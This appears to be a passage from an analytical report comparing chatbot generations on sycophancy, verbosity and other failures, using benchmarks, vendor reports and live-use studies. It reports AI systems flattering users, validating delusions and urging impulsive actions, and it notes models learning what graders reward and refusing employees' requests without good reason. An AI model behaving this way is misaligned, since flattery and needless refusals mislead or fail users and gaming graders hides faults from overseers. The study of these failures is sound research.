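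These figures aren't failure rates, because GPT-4o judged three of the four measures and sympathy for someone who behaved badly can be appropriate. The study also tested only one model from each company, so it can't show a trend. It does show that recent chatbots often take the user's side in a quarrel, even though they rarely give in on the simplest older tests. Changing the judge or simulator between generations can distort a comparison, and so can changing how the chatbot is accessed. ChatGPT could look 18 points more sycophantic if researchers tested one generation through the programming interface and the next through the product.

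### What targeted training changed

Some of the most harmful conversations are too rare to study with an ordinary random sample. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 2,000 messages would probably contain none. But OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users showed such signs each week, which would be about 560,000 people if ChatGPT had the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive reported that month.

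OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5 for these conversations and reports 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. That range is OpenAI's own estimate from live traffic. The company also ran automated tests and asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the updated model with GPT-4o.

| Type of conversation | Undesired responses in live traffic | Acceptable answers in automated tests | Undesired responses, judged by clinicians |
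|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania or delusions | −65% | 27% to 92% | −39% |
| Self-harm or suicide | −65% | 77% to 91% | −52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | −80% | 50% to 97% | −42% |

The first two columns of results compare the update with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, while the clinicians' column compares it with GPT-4o. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 difficult responses and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Their figures are the best evidence that people with relevant expertise would see an improvement, but the clinicians worked with OpenAI, and the reductions they found are smaller than the headline range.

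The automated results should be treated with more caution. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that language models did the grading and that OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. The older version was therefore likely to score poorly. OpenAI also used the same definitions of good and bad answers to train and test the new version, so part of the gain may come from learning what the graders look for.

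The addendum also reports that the update slightly reduced factual accuracy. On SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, correct answers fell from 46% to 44% and wrong ones rose from 49% to 52%. The same update greatly improved behaviour, which counts against the idea that factual errors fall while behavioural failures persist.

The update may also explain a change in GPT-5's behaviour reported in the delusion audit. Kirgis and colleagues compared their early October tests with an August run of the same 14 opening messages. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour when tested through the programming interface. By October, helpful behaviour was far more common. OpenAI released its update on 3 October, and says the interface provides whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses. If the update caused the reversal, some of the apparent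 improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 came from OpenAI's training after GPT-5's release.

Anthropic tried a similar approach with relationship advice. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people sought guidance on their own lives. An automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

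Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations with the same kinds of pressure, such as a flood of one-sided detail, and used them to train Claude Opus 4.7. To test the result, it gave newer models real conversations in which earlier models had flattered the user, and had them continue as if the earlier replies were their own. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations and improved on other subjects too. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure, while Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy but pointed out the anxious thoughts the user had described.

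The halving applies to these difficult conversations, so the live rate didn't necessarily fall from 25% to 12.5%. Anthropic also says it can't attribute the improvement to the new training, because many other things changed between the two models.

Work on one kind of long conversation may not help with another. In a later post about risks that become clear only over time, OpenAI says its current work covers self-harm and harm to others. That leaves out cases where a chatbot gradually takes the user's side in a quarrel.

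### Why capability alone may not cure flattery

Training on approval can reward flattery however much a model knows. Suppose a rater gives an answer *q* points for being right, but notices whether it is right only with probability *d*. The rater also gives *f* points for agreement with their own view. When the rater is wrong, an honest correction earns *d* × *q* points on average and agreement earns *f*, so training favours agreement when

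*f* > *d* × *q*.

This condition doesn't depend on whether the model knows the right answer. With invented values of *q* = 10 and *f* = 2, honesty wins in arithmetic, where raters notice errors 90% of the time and a correction earns 9 points. If raters hear only one side of a quarrel and recognise the better judgment only 10% of the time, honesty earns 1 point and agreement wins. A more capable model could even be better at working out what the user wants to hear.

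This would explain why models resist a false date more readily than a flattering account of a quarrel. To find out whether approval is the main cause, Yang and colleagues tested three small models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. The first version is the base model, which has learned only to continue text. Developers then train it on example answers, and after that on preferences between answers. Two of the models also had a final stage that rewarded checkable results. The table shows average sycophancy scores for the three models.

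| Test | Base model | After examples | After preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a right answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Adopts the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Social sycophancy | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

The final models were less likely than the base models to give in to users on facts, but more likely to adopt users' opinions and protect their self-image. Most of the increase came from training on example answers. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four.

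Yang and colleagues conclude that approval training is probably not the primary cause. That is convincing for the preference stage of these three models, but approval can influence training earlier. If developers choose example answers because people like them, or copy them from a chatbot that already flatters, a model can learn to please before the preference stage. The models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The base models received a different kind of prompt, so the first column is the least comparable.

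Users do not always want more flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbots slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the baseline versions, and they preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o. Users may like the present level of agreement without wanting more, which would give companies little reason to increase or remove it.

The emotional-support study also suggests that training matters more than size. Among Qwen models, the quality of support correlated more strongly with release generation (0.80) than with number of parameters (0.57). Turning reasoning on or off in 11 models made no clear difference to how much they held back from giving advice.

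Developers can therefore reduce these behaviours without a more capable model, but they can also bring them back. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. That October, after users complained that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI's chief executive announced a version that would let them choose a personality closer to GPT-4o's.

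## Adding up the failures that remain

A test for flattery or missing questions measures one kind of fault, but a chatbot user may meet any of them. UXBench and its successor, UXBench Pro, measure these faults together. Both start from requests that Yuanbao, an assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent, once answered badly. Other models answer the same requests, and a reward model predicts whether each new answer would have satisfied the user.

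### Successive models on the same difficult requests

For UXBench, Hong and colleagues gave 26 models 4,900 such requests. In a second test, the models replied to 500 complaints, each shown with the earlier conversation and the answer that caused it. The table lists the share of answers that the reward model rated satisfactory, from the oldest model in each line to the newest.

| Line | Models | Requests that had failed | Replies to complaints |
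|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.5 | 34.7%, 37.1%, 30.8%, 41.2% | 6.9%, 7.4%, 5.4%, 9.9% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 | 37.9%, 44.3%, 44.5% | 9.4%, 12.8%, 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5, 3.1 | 50.8%, 57.1% | 4.0%, 9.2% |
| Gemini Flash | 2.5, 3.0 | 36.1%, 52.7% | 4.6%, 12.7% |
| DeepSeek | V3, V3.2, V4 Pro | 35.9%, 41.2%, 49.7% | 3.6%, 7.0%, 11.0% |
| GLM | 5, 5.1 | 53.0%, 56.6% | 10.4%, 11.2% |
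| Kimi | K2.5, K2.6 | 50.3%, 52.3% | 11.2%, 11.4% |

Scores on the failed requests rose in 10 of the 11 steps from one model to the next, with a median gain of 5.3 points. GPT-5.2 scored 6.3 points lower than GPT-5.1, although Hong and colleagues write that newer generations "consistently outperform" earlier ones in the same family. With 4,900 requests, the margin of error on a difference is about 2 points, so chance doesn't explain GPT-5.2's drop, though it could explain the 0.2-point difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

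Even the best model satisfied the judge on only 57.1% of the requests, while failures in Potts and Sudhof's replay fell from 41.7% to under 10%. The two results are not directly comparable, because the original answers in the replay came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while Yuanbao gave its answers in early 2026, when some of the models in the table were already old. UXBench also leaves out all the requests that Yuanbao handled well, so it is better suited to comparing models on difficult requests than to estimating how often they fail in ordinary use.

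### What the judge lets through

The reward model passes about 28% of the answers that users disliked. It would therefore probably rate roughly 28% of Yuanbao's original answers as satisfactory, although every one of them had drawn negative feedback. GPT-5.2's 30.8% is barely better than leaving those answers unrepaired.

Measured from that baseline, the differences between generations are larger than they look. The judge also passes 82.1% of the answers that users liked, so the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend for failure rates gives

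true share of satisfactory answers = (observed share − 0.276) / 0.545.

The formula lowers GPT-5's 34.7% to 13%, GPT-5.5's 41.2% to 25%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 57.1% to 54%. These estimates are rough, because the judge's error rates evidently vary between models. For GPT-5 mini, which scored 24.0%, the formula gives a negative share.

The formula doesn't work for replies to complaints. A judge with the usual error rates would have passed 28% of them even if every one had been bad, but this judge passed at most 12.8%. It must be much stricter in these conversations, perhaps because it learned from its training data that people who have just complained rarely like the next reply. The 12.8% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many users a good reply could win back, although the rise within most model lines suggests that newer models reply to complaints somewhat better.

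Hong and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to how models respond. An apology was the main strategy in 46% of replies and agreement with the user in 29%, while only 3.6% went straight to a correction. But these categories seem to describe how a reply opens. One example classed as an apology says sorry for rambling and then gives the direct answer. The instructions also told the models to acknowledge the earlier answer's shortcomings when necessary, which would encourage apologies. When the researchers had four models reason about the complaint first, all did better, but none reached 18%.

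Seeing the failed answer may make it harder for a model to produce a better one. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) had small code models try again after their programs failed. When a model saw its own failed program, 33% to 68% of its retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when it started afresh. Fresh attempts also succeeded more often. In UXBench, the models see another assistant's answer rather than their own, so the effect may be weaker there.

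### How capability relates to the scores

On the UXBench website, Hong and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.31 between models' rankings on general capability and on UXBench. If all 26 models are in that comparison, chance would produce a correlation this strong about one time in eight. Their paper gives the example of Claude Opus 4.7, a leading coding model that scored below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

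UXBench agrees better with tests that also score answers to open-ended requests. Hong and colleagues compare nine models on three such tests in English, and their figures give rank correlations with UXBench of about 0.7 for Arena-Hard, 0.6 for WildBench and 0.5 for AlpacaEval. Even so, GPT-5.5 comes second on AlpacaEval and joint seventh on UXBench.

Differences between companies probably obscure part of the relation between capability and failures. The researchers found that Chinese models had an advantage on requests that needed local knowledge, and that tone mattered too. In Chinese, a plain admission that the user was right was received better than formal thanks for the correction. A model's tone and its knowledge of China may depend more on who made it than on how capable it is. Comparing generations within one model line removes much of that variation, and the gains are fairly regular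 in those comparisons.

Two small open models support this. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.4% on the failed requests, and Qwen3-8B, which is newer and only slightly larger, scored 23.2%. The improvement must come mostly from something other than size, such as better data or training methods.

Simple instructions were no substitute for a better model. The researchers prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro to be brief and correct, format its answers clearly and attend to the user's intent, but its score on 1,000 requests hardly changed. GPT-5 did give much less unwanted advice when Huang and colleagues told it to hold back. That instruction suited every conversation in their test, whereas a general instruction to be brief may improve one answer but make another omit something the user needed.

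### Repair rates by type of failure

UXBench's overall scores don't show which faults the newer answers avoid. For *UXBench Pro*, Hong and colleagues gave seven assistants 1,000 requests and calculated a repair rate for several types of original failure. The repair rate is the share of new answers that a second reward model judged satisfactory. The rate across all requests and assistants was 0.429.

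| Fault in the original answer | Repair rate |
|---|---|
| Factual error | 0.548 |
| Misread intent | 0.531 |
| Verbosity | 0.328 |
| Formatting | 0.324 |

The assistants repaired factual errors most often, which fits the claim that factual errors fall while behavioural failures persist. But they repaired misread requests, which are a behavioural failure, almost as often. The difference of 0.017 could easily be chance, since the factual group has only 68 requests. The assistants repaired problems with what an answer says clearly more often than problems with how it is presented. An assistant that understands the request and gets the facts right may still write three paragraphs where the user wanted a sentence.

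Stronger assistants also repaired more failures of every type. The correlation between an assistant's overall strength and its repair rate ranged from 0.76 to 0.99 across types. If behaviour were independent of capability, the correlation for verbosity and formatting should be near zero.

That is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim, but it is weaker than it looks from the figures. With seven assistants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the lowest of these is barely significant. Each assistant comes from a different company, so none of the comparisons is between two generations of the same company's assistant. The paper's main ranking of strength comes from the same reward model used to judge whether an answer is a repair. If Hong and colleagues used that ranking here, any bias in the model's scoring affects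 both sides of the correlation.

The choice of requests may also contribute. The researchers had language models debate whether each request belonged in the test, based partly on whether it could separate stronger systems from weaker ones. They also used the debate to remove requests that were ambiguous or impossible to answer. This makes sense for a benchmark, but it leaves out many cases where an assistant ought to ask a question.

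### What perfect accuracy would add

In *UXBench Pro*, factual errors account for 6.8% of the requests, and verbosity and formatting together account for 34.7%. Multiplying each share by its repair rate gives the number of failures that remain, averaged over the seven assistants.

| Original fault | Requests | Repaired | Still failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 68 | 37 | 31 |
| Verbosity or formatting | 347 | 113 | 234 |
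| All others | 585 | 279 | 306 |
| Total | 1,000 | 429 | 571 |

If a type of failure makes up a share *w* of the requests and has a repair rate *q*, repairing all of it would raise the overall rate by

*w*(1 − *q*).

Unrepaired factual errors make up 0.068 × 0.452, or 0.031, of all failures, so repairing every one of them would raise the overall repair rate only from 0.429 to about 0.460. Repairing all the failures of length and formatting would raise it to about 0.66. If those two kinds of failure were just repaired as often as factual errors are now, the overall rate would rise to about 0.51, more than twice the gain from repairing every factual error.

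This calculation uses labels from the original answers, so it assumes that the new answers fail for the same reasons, and they may not. If an original answer gave a wrong date, a newer model may give the right date in a rambling reply that the judge rejects. Perfect accuracy wouldn't help with that request, so the gain could be smaller than 0.031. The gain could also be larger, because a new answer might contain a false statement where the original failed on length. Labelling the faults in the new answers would show which effect is bigger.

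The repair rate for factual errors could be too low or too high. Hong and colleagues ran the assistants without web search or reasoning, so products that can look things up might do better. The judge couldn't look things up either, so it may have passed answers that were fluent but false.

The judge's verdict is also hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues built the judge to compare two answers, and the paper doesn't explain how they used it to rate a single answer as satisfactory. If it compared each new answer with the disliked original, a rate of 0.5 would mean no improvement, and 0.429 would mean the new answers were slightly worse on the whole. Readers can still compare the repair rates for different types, but the overall figure may not be the share of users who would now be satisfied.

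### When the same model gets a second chance

Some of these repairs are due to regression to the mean. They would have happened without a newer model, since a model that failed on a request often succeeds when it tries again.

Suppose an assistant receives 800 easy requests and 200 hard ones, and has a 10% chance of failing each easy request and a 60% chance of failing each hard one. It fails on 80 easy requests and 120 hard ones. If it then retries the 200 requests it failed, it will succeed on about 72 of the easy ones and 48 of the hard ones, so it appears to have fixed 60% of its failures even though the assistant hasn't changed.

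In general, if *f* is the chance of failure on a request, the expected repair rate on a second attempt is

1 − (mean of *f* ²) / (mean of *f*).

In the example, the mean of *f* is 0.20 and the mean of *f*² is 0.08, which again gives 0.60. The rate would be 0.80 if every request had the same 20% chance of failing, and zero if the assistant always failed on some requests and never on the others. The effect therefore depends on how consistently a model fails on the same requests, which can't be measured from a single answer to each request.

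Users' reactions also vary by chance, since someone in a hurry may dislike an answer they would have accepted on another day. The filter for *UXBench Pro* probably removed some of these cases, because the debating models also checked whether the original answer was deficient. They rejected about a third of the sessions. But a bad answer can still be a rare lapse by a model that usually does better, so the filter doesn't remove the whole effect.

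Regression to the mean inflates repair rates, but it mostly doesn't affect comparisons between two later models. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 received the same 4,900 requests, and neither had produced the original answers, so luck in those answers gave neither an advantage. A model closely related to the one behind Yuanbao would be an exception, because the requests would over-represent its habitual mistakes and make it look worse than it is. A new set of answers from the original model would show how much of a repair rate reflects progress.

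### One company's judge and users

Tencent developed the assistant, collected the conversations and built both reward models on its own Hunyuan-3 model. The judges show little sign of favouring Tencent, since Hunyuan-3 came tenth of 26 in UXBench and third of seven in the main ranking of *UXBench Pro*.

A more serious problem is that the two judges rank other models differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in UXBench and last in *UXBench Pro*. The later test ran the assistants without reasoning, which may have hurt Gemini, and its judge also took a profile of each user into account. But both sets of requests come from complaints about the same assistant, and the reversal shows how much a ranking can depend on the set-up.

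The gap between two models in the same line can also shrink when a different judge scores them. In UXBench, GLM-5.1 scored 3.6 points higher than GLM-5 with Hong and colleagues' reward model, but only 0.2 to 1.6 points higher with three general-purpose judges.

Human judgments partly agree with those of the first reward model. In a blind comparison on a small sample, Hong and colleagues had five experts choose between an answer the model had labeled good and one it had labeled bad. The experts preferred the one labeled good 83.3% of the time. They also preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to Gemini 2.5 Flash's in 73.3% of comparisons. These results support the direction of the larger differences, but not the exact percentages.

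It is harder to tell whether a particular user would be satisfied. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, tested this independently of Tencent. They used 6,474 answers rated by the 90 Chinese users who had asked for help with planning recipes, gifts, trips and learning. The best automatic judge, which had a summary of each user's earlier ratings, reached an F1 score of 0.37 at finding the answers that users rated 3 or lower out of 5. F1 combines the share of these low-rated answers that a judge finds with the share of the answers it flags that were in fact rated low. A judge with a score of 0.37 might find 37% of the low-rated answers and be right about 37% of those it flags. General-purpose judges without the rating history scored between 0.17 and 0.30.

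Wang and colleagues therefore recommend their test as a cheap way to screen models before trying them on people. It is reasonable to treat both UXBench tests with the same caution.

The mix of faults may also be particular to Yuanbao and its users. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) provides a partial check with 621 reports of dissatisfaction with voice assistants. Of these, 17.2% were about overlong answers, 13.2% about misread intent and 6.3% about incomplete answers. Yuanbao's users are therefore not the only ones who complain about verbosity, but the share is smaller than the 34.3% in UXBench, even though a listener can't skim a spoken answer.

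### Errors that nobody complained about

The 6.8% is the most doubtful number in the sum. UXBench, which draws on the same assistant's logs, put factual errors at 11.0% of failures and unreliable information at another 10.1%. Both tests start from complaints, so they miss errors that users believed. Potts and Sudhof observe that confident wrong answers often cite real-sounding sources and give very specific details, so they look much like good ones.

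Suppose users are less likely to report a factual error than any other fault. The table shows how this affects the remaining failures, assuming assistants repair unreported errors at the same rate as reported ones.

| Users report factual errors | Factual errors left | Verbosity or formatting left | Others left | Factual share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As often as other faults | 31 | 234 | 306 | 5% |
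| A third as often | 93 | 234 | 306 | 15% |
| A tenth as often | 310 | 234 | 306 | 36% |

Factual errors would overtake verbosity and formatting if users reported them less than about one seventh as often as other faults, which is a large difference but not an implausible one. The assumption about repair may also be too generous, because a false belief common in training text may mislead the user, the original assistant and its successor.

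The sum also counts every failure equally, although a wrong drug dose can do far more harm than an extra paragraph. The adjustments for underreporting and harm multiply, and neither can be estimated from complaints. If users are a third as likely to report a factual error as another fault, and an average factual error does two and a half times as much harm as an overlong or badly formatted answer, the two groups do about the same total harm (93 × 2.5 = 232.5, against 234).

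## Comparing generations in live use

Replays such as UXBench give every model the same requests, but in live use the users and their requests change along with the models. Researchers can randomly give some users the old model and others the new one, compare the weeks before and after a release, or have people do the same task with each model.

### How harder requests can hide an improvement

In this invented example, a newer model fails less often on both easy and hard requests, but its users send it many more hard ones.

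| | Easy requests | Easy requests that fail | Hard requests | Hard requests that fail | All requests that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 80% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 18% |
| Later | 40% | 5% | 60% | 30% | 20% |

The overall failure rate rises from 18% to 20% although the model has improved on both kinds of request. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. To remove it, researchers apply both models' failure rates to one fixed mix of requests:

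failure rate at a fixed mix = sum of (share of each type × failure rate on that type).

With the earlier mix, the newer model would fail on 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%, or 10% of requests, compared with 18% for the older one. With the later mix, the newer model would fail on 20%, compared with 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50%, or 34%, for the older one. The newer model's failure rate is a little over 40% lower in both cases, but the difference is 8 percentage points with the earlier mix and 14 with the later one, so a study has to state which mix it used.

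Someone deciding whether to switch models needs to compare failure rates on the same mix of requests, preferably their own. If they send only easy requests, their failure rate will fall from 10% to 5%. The 20% figure is the one to use for how often chatbot users get a bad answer today.

That 20% failure rate doesn't mean users are worse off than before. Out of every 100 requests, the number of hard ones that succeed rises from 10 to 42, while the number of easy ones that succeed falls from 72 to 38. If the hard tasks matter more to people, they have gained a lot despite slightly more failures. But they may be worse off if they used to take those hard questions to a doctor or a lawyer.

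The calculation also depends on how researchers sort requests by difficulty. They have to judge difficulty from the request itself, because defining "hard" requests as those the older model failed would make any later model look better. Broad categories can also hide changes in difficulty. If the hard requests of 2026 are harder than those of 2024, the fixed-mix figure will understate the improvement.

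### Random assignment on live traffic

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the old or the new model over the same days. The two groups have similar people and needs on average, so the company can compare them without sorting their requests first. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes small A/B tests that the company runs before it updates ChatGPT. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

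Random assignment doesn't keep the requests equal for long, because people with the better model may soon start asking it for more. The fairest comparison uses each user's first request, sent before they have seen an answer from the model. For later requests, the company can hold the mix of requests fixed or measure results per user, such as how many tasks each one finished in a week. It should also assign whole users rather than single messages, because otherwise one model may have to continue a conversation that has already gone wrong with the other.

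These tests can need very large groups. In the logs of the Chinese assistant behind UXBench, users clicked the dislike button in 0.16% of sessions. A company would need about 930,000 sessions with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one tenth in that rate, at the usual 5% significance level. If people labelled random conversations and found that 20% failed, they would need about 6,000 from each model to detect a fall to 18%.

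Click data is attractive because a large company can quickly collect it from a million sessions, whereas labelling 12,000 conversations takes months of someone's time. But clicks measure whether users liked an answer, which isn't the same as whether it served them well.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users, although it had done well in its live test. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

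OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It launched the update despite the testers' doubts, and later described this as "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

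Nothing suggests that the random assignment went wrong. The users in the test probably did prefer the new version, and the mistake was to treat their preference as evidence that it served them better. Approval and failures can rise together. Suppose an older model gives 80 good answers and 20 bad ones, and users like 80% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones, or 70 in total. A newer version replaces 10 of the good answers with flattering bad ones, and users like 9 of those 10. Users now like 71 answers, but the number of bad answers has risen from 20 to 30.

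A short test can also miss harm that takes time to appear. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, a user might give a thumbs-up to a reply that encourages them to quit their job, then regret quitting a month later.

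A live comparison needs at least one outcome that doesn't depend on the user's immediate approval. A company could have people label random conversations from both models without knowing which model produced each one, or ask users weeks later whether the advice worked. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

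### Before and after a release

Outsiders can't assign ChatGPT's users to different models, so they usually have to compare the periods before and after a release. This works only if the users, their requests and the rest of the product stay much the same, but releases often change all three.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, draws on about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI. Requests involving images and other media rose sharply when OpenAI launched a new image generator in March 2025, and they remained more common than before. These requests got the least favourable reactions of any topic, with only 1.7 good reactions for each bad one. A comparison across that date could therefore show satisfaction falling even if the answers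 to every kind of request were as good as before.

Access to a new model can also depend on whether the user pays. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 in ChatGPT only to Plus subscribers, so comparing GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 conversations in ChatGPT that spring also meant comparing subscribers with everyone else. GPT-4o was available to free users and subscribers from its launch in May 2024.

A staged release allows a better comparison. Suppose one group gets the new model in June and another keeps the old one until August. Between May and July, the first group's failure rate falls from 20% to 15%. The second group's falls from 20% to 18%, perhaps because students on holiday send easier requests. The estimated effect of the new model is the difference between the two falls, 3 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed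 by the same amount, which is doubtful if the first group paid for early access.

One model name can also cover several versions. Between May 2024 and the start of May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name. A before-and-after study that treats GPT-4o as one model may therefore mistake a change that happened months earlier for an effect of its successor.

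### Nine months of reactions to ChatGPT

Chatterji and colleagues also tracked how users reacted to ChatGPT's answers. GPT-5 classified interactions as good, bad or unknown based on the user's next message. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. The bad share of interactions rated good or bad therefore fell from about 25% to under 20%.

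This is a favourable trend in a very large sample of real use, but the classifier was poor. On a test set of 149 messages, its agreement with the majority of human labellers was only 0.14 (kappa), and the humans' agreement with one another was 0.20. The labellers saw only what the user wrote, not ChatGPT's answers, and it is often impossible to tell from a follow-up question whether someone is pleased.

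Chatterji and colleagues also checked the classifier against about 60,000 answers that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It labelled interactions good 9.5 times as often as bad after a thumbs-up, but was about equally likely to choose either label after a thumbs-down. It therefore identified satisfied users much better than dissatisfied ones.

A classifier with those error rates would make a real improvement look smaller than it is. The correction that Lee and colleagues recommend for judge models changes a measured fall from 25% to 20% into one from about 38% to 26%. But people who click these buttons are unusual, and 86% of their clicks were thumbs-up, so the error rates may not apply to everyone else.

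Changes in how often people asked about two topics, technical help and multimedia, don't explain the improvement. Between July 2024 and July 2025, technical help fell from 12% of messages to about 5%, and multimedia rose from 2% to just over 7%. Both topics had low ratios of good to bad reactions, so the fall in technical help would have lowered the share of bad reactions, while the rise in multimedia would have raised it. By a rough calculation, the two changes together would have raised that share by less than half a percentage point.

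A change in what users ask for may also explain some of the rise in the ratio. Chatterji and colleagues separate requests for information or advice from requests to produce something, such as an email or a program. The first kind rose from just under half of messages to 51.6%, while the second fell from a similar share to 34.6%. Users reacted considerably better when they had asked for information or advice, so the published ratio, which isn't adjusted for this shift, would have risen somewhat even if ChatGPT had not improved.

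The series also doesn't compare two generations. It ends just before GPT-5 was added to ChatGPT in August 2025, and during the months it covers, OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o and added the reasoning models o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini. Users may have become happier because the answers were more useful or because they were more flattering, and the classifier can't distinguish between these causes.

### A workplace assistant that improved

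Piskala, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Goal*, measured more directly whether users got what they came for. The researchers, who work at Amazon, studied AIDA, an assistant that answers employees' questions on topics such as leave, expenses and computer problems. They divided each conversation into goals, such as finding out a policy or booking a room. Three language models then voted on whether each answer was good, and people settled the cases where all three disagreed.

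AIDA succeeded on 78% of 1,915 sampled goals, but on only 66% of those that took more than one exchange. Piskala and colleagues conclude that longer conversations greatly increase the risk of failure, but their scoring rule makes a gap almost inevitable. They count a goal as failed if any answer was bad, even if the user then rephrased the question and got what they needed. If 82% of single answers are good and errors are independent, two answers will both be good only 67% of the time. People also often write again because the first answer was bad. The 66% could therefore come from an assistant that is just as reliable on the second answer as on the first.

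AIDA's success rate rose from 64% in February to 78% in April 2025, and the rate for goals that involved several exchanges rose by 12 points. The 14-point overall gain is too large to be due to chance with samples of this size. The paper's abstract gives a similar rise, from 63% to 79%, over six months.

The causes are harder to separate. Piskala and colleagues credit better access to sources, better routing of questions to the right part of the system, upgraded models, and more flexible behaviour such as asking clarifying questions. AIDA acquired all of these in the same period, so the figures can't show how much a new model would have achieved alone. The causes of the remaining failures suggest that it might not have been enough:

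| First thing that went wrong | Failed goals | Share of the 427 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Found no relevant information | 164 | 38% |
| Misunderstood the request | 116 | 27% |
| Found the wrong information | 70 | 16% |
| Technical fault | 43 | 10% |
| Refused without good reason | 17 | 4% |
| Other | 17 | 4% |

More than half of the failures began with the search for information. The company could fix some of those by adding missing pages to AIDA's sources, without changing the model. Misunderstood requests, which made up 27% of failures, are a better measure of the model itself, but Piskala and colleagues don't report how that category changed between February and April.

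Human reviewers fully agreed with the judges' labels in only about 75% of cases, and Piskala and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss false answers that read well. Employees may also have learned which questions AIDA could handle and stopped asking the others, which would raise the success rate even if AIDA had not improved.

### Trials in which people do a set task

When a trial gives everyone the same task, users can't bring harder requests to the better model. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues used this design, and its chatbots identified illnesses far better alone than with members of the public. Participants also had to choose the right level of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The models chose correctly 56.3% of the time when they had the whole scenario. Participants who used them chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, about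 the same as the control group.

The trial compared three models from different companies, not successive generations, but it shows that a result at one stage can be a poor guide to the result at the next.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Named one in conversation with a participant | Relevant conditions the participant then listed, 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
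| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |

Command R+ did worst when tested alone and best in conversation, but its users listed the fewest relevant conditions. The percentages in the middle column have margins of about 6 points, so Command R+'s lead there could be due to chance. These results give no reason to expect that users would do better with a newer model whose score when tested alone rose from 91% to 99%.

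Tests without real users didn't predict the outcome either. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while participants using it had a success rate below 20%. They also repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the participants. The simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for real people. Simulated and real participants also did well on different scenarios.

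Trials with many people can also reveal inconsistency that one expert tester might miss. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

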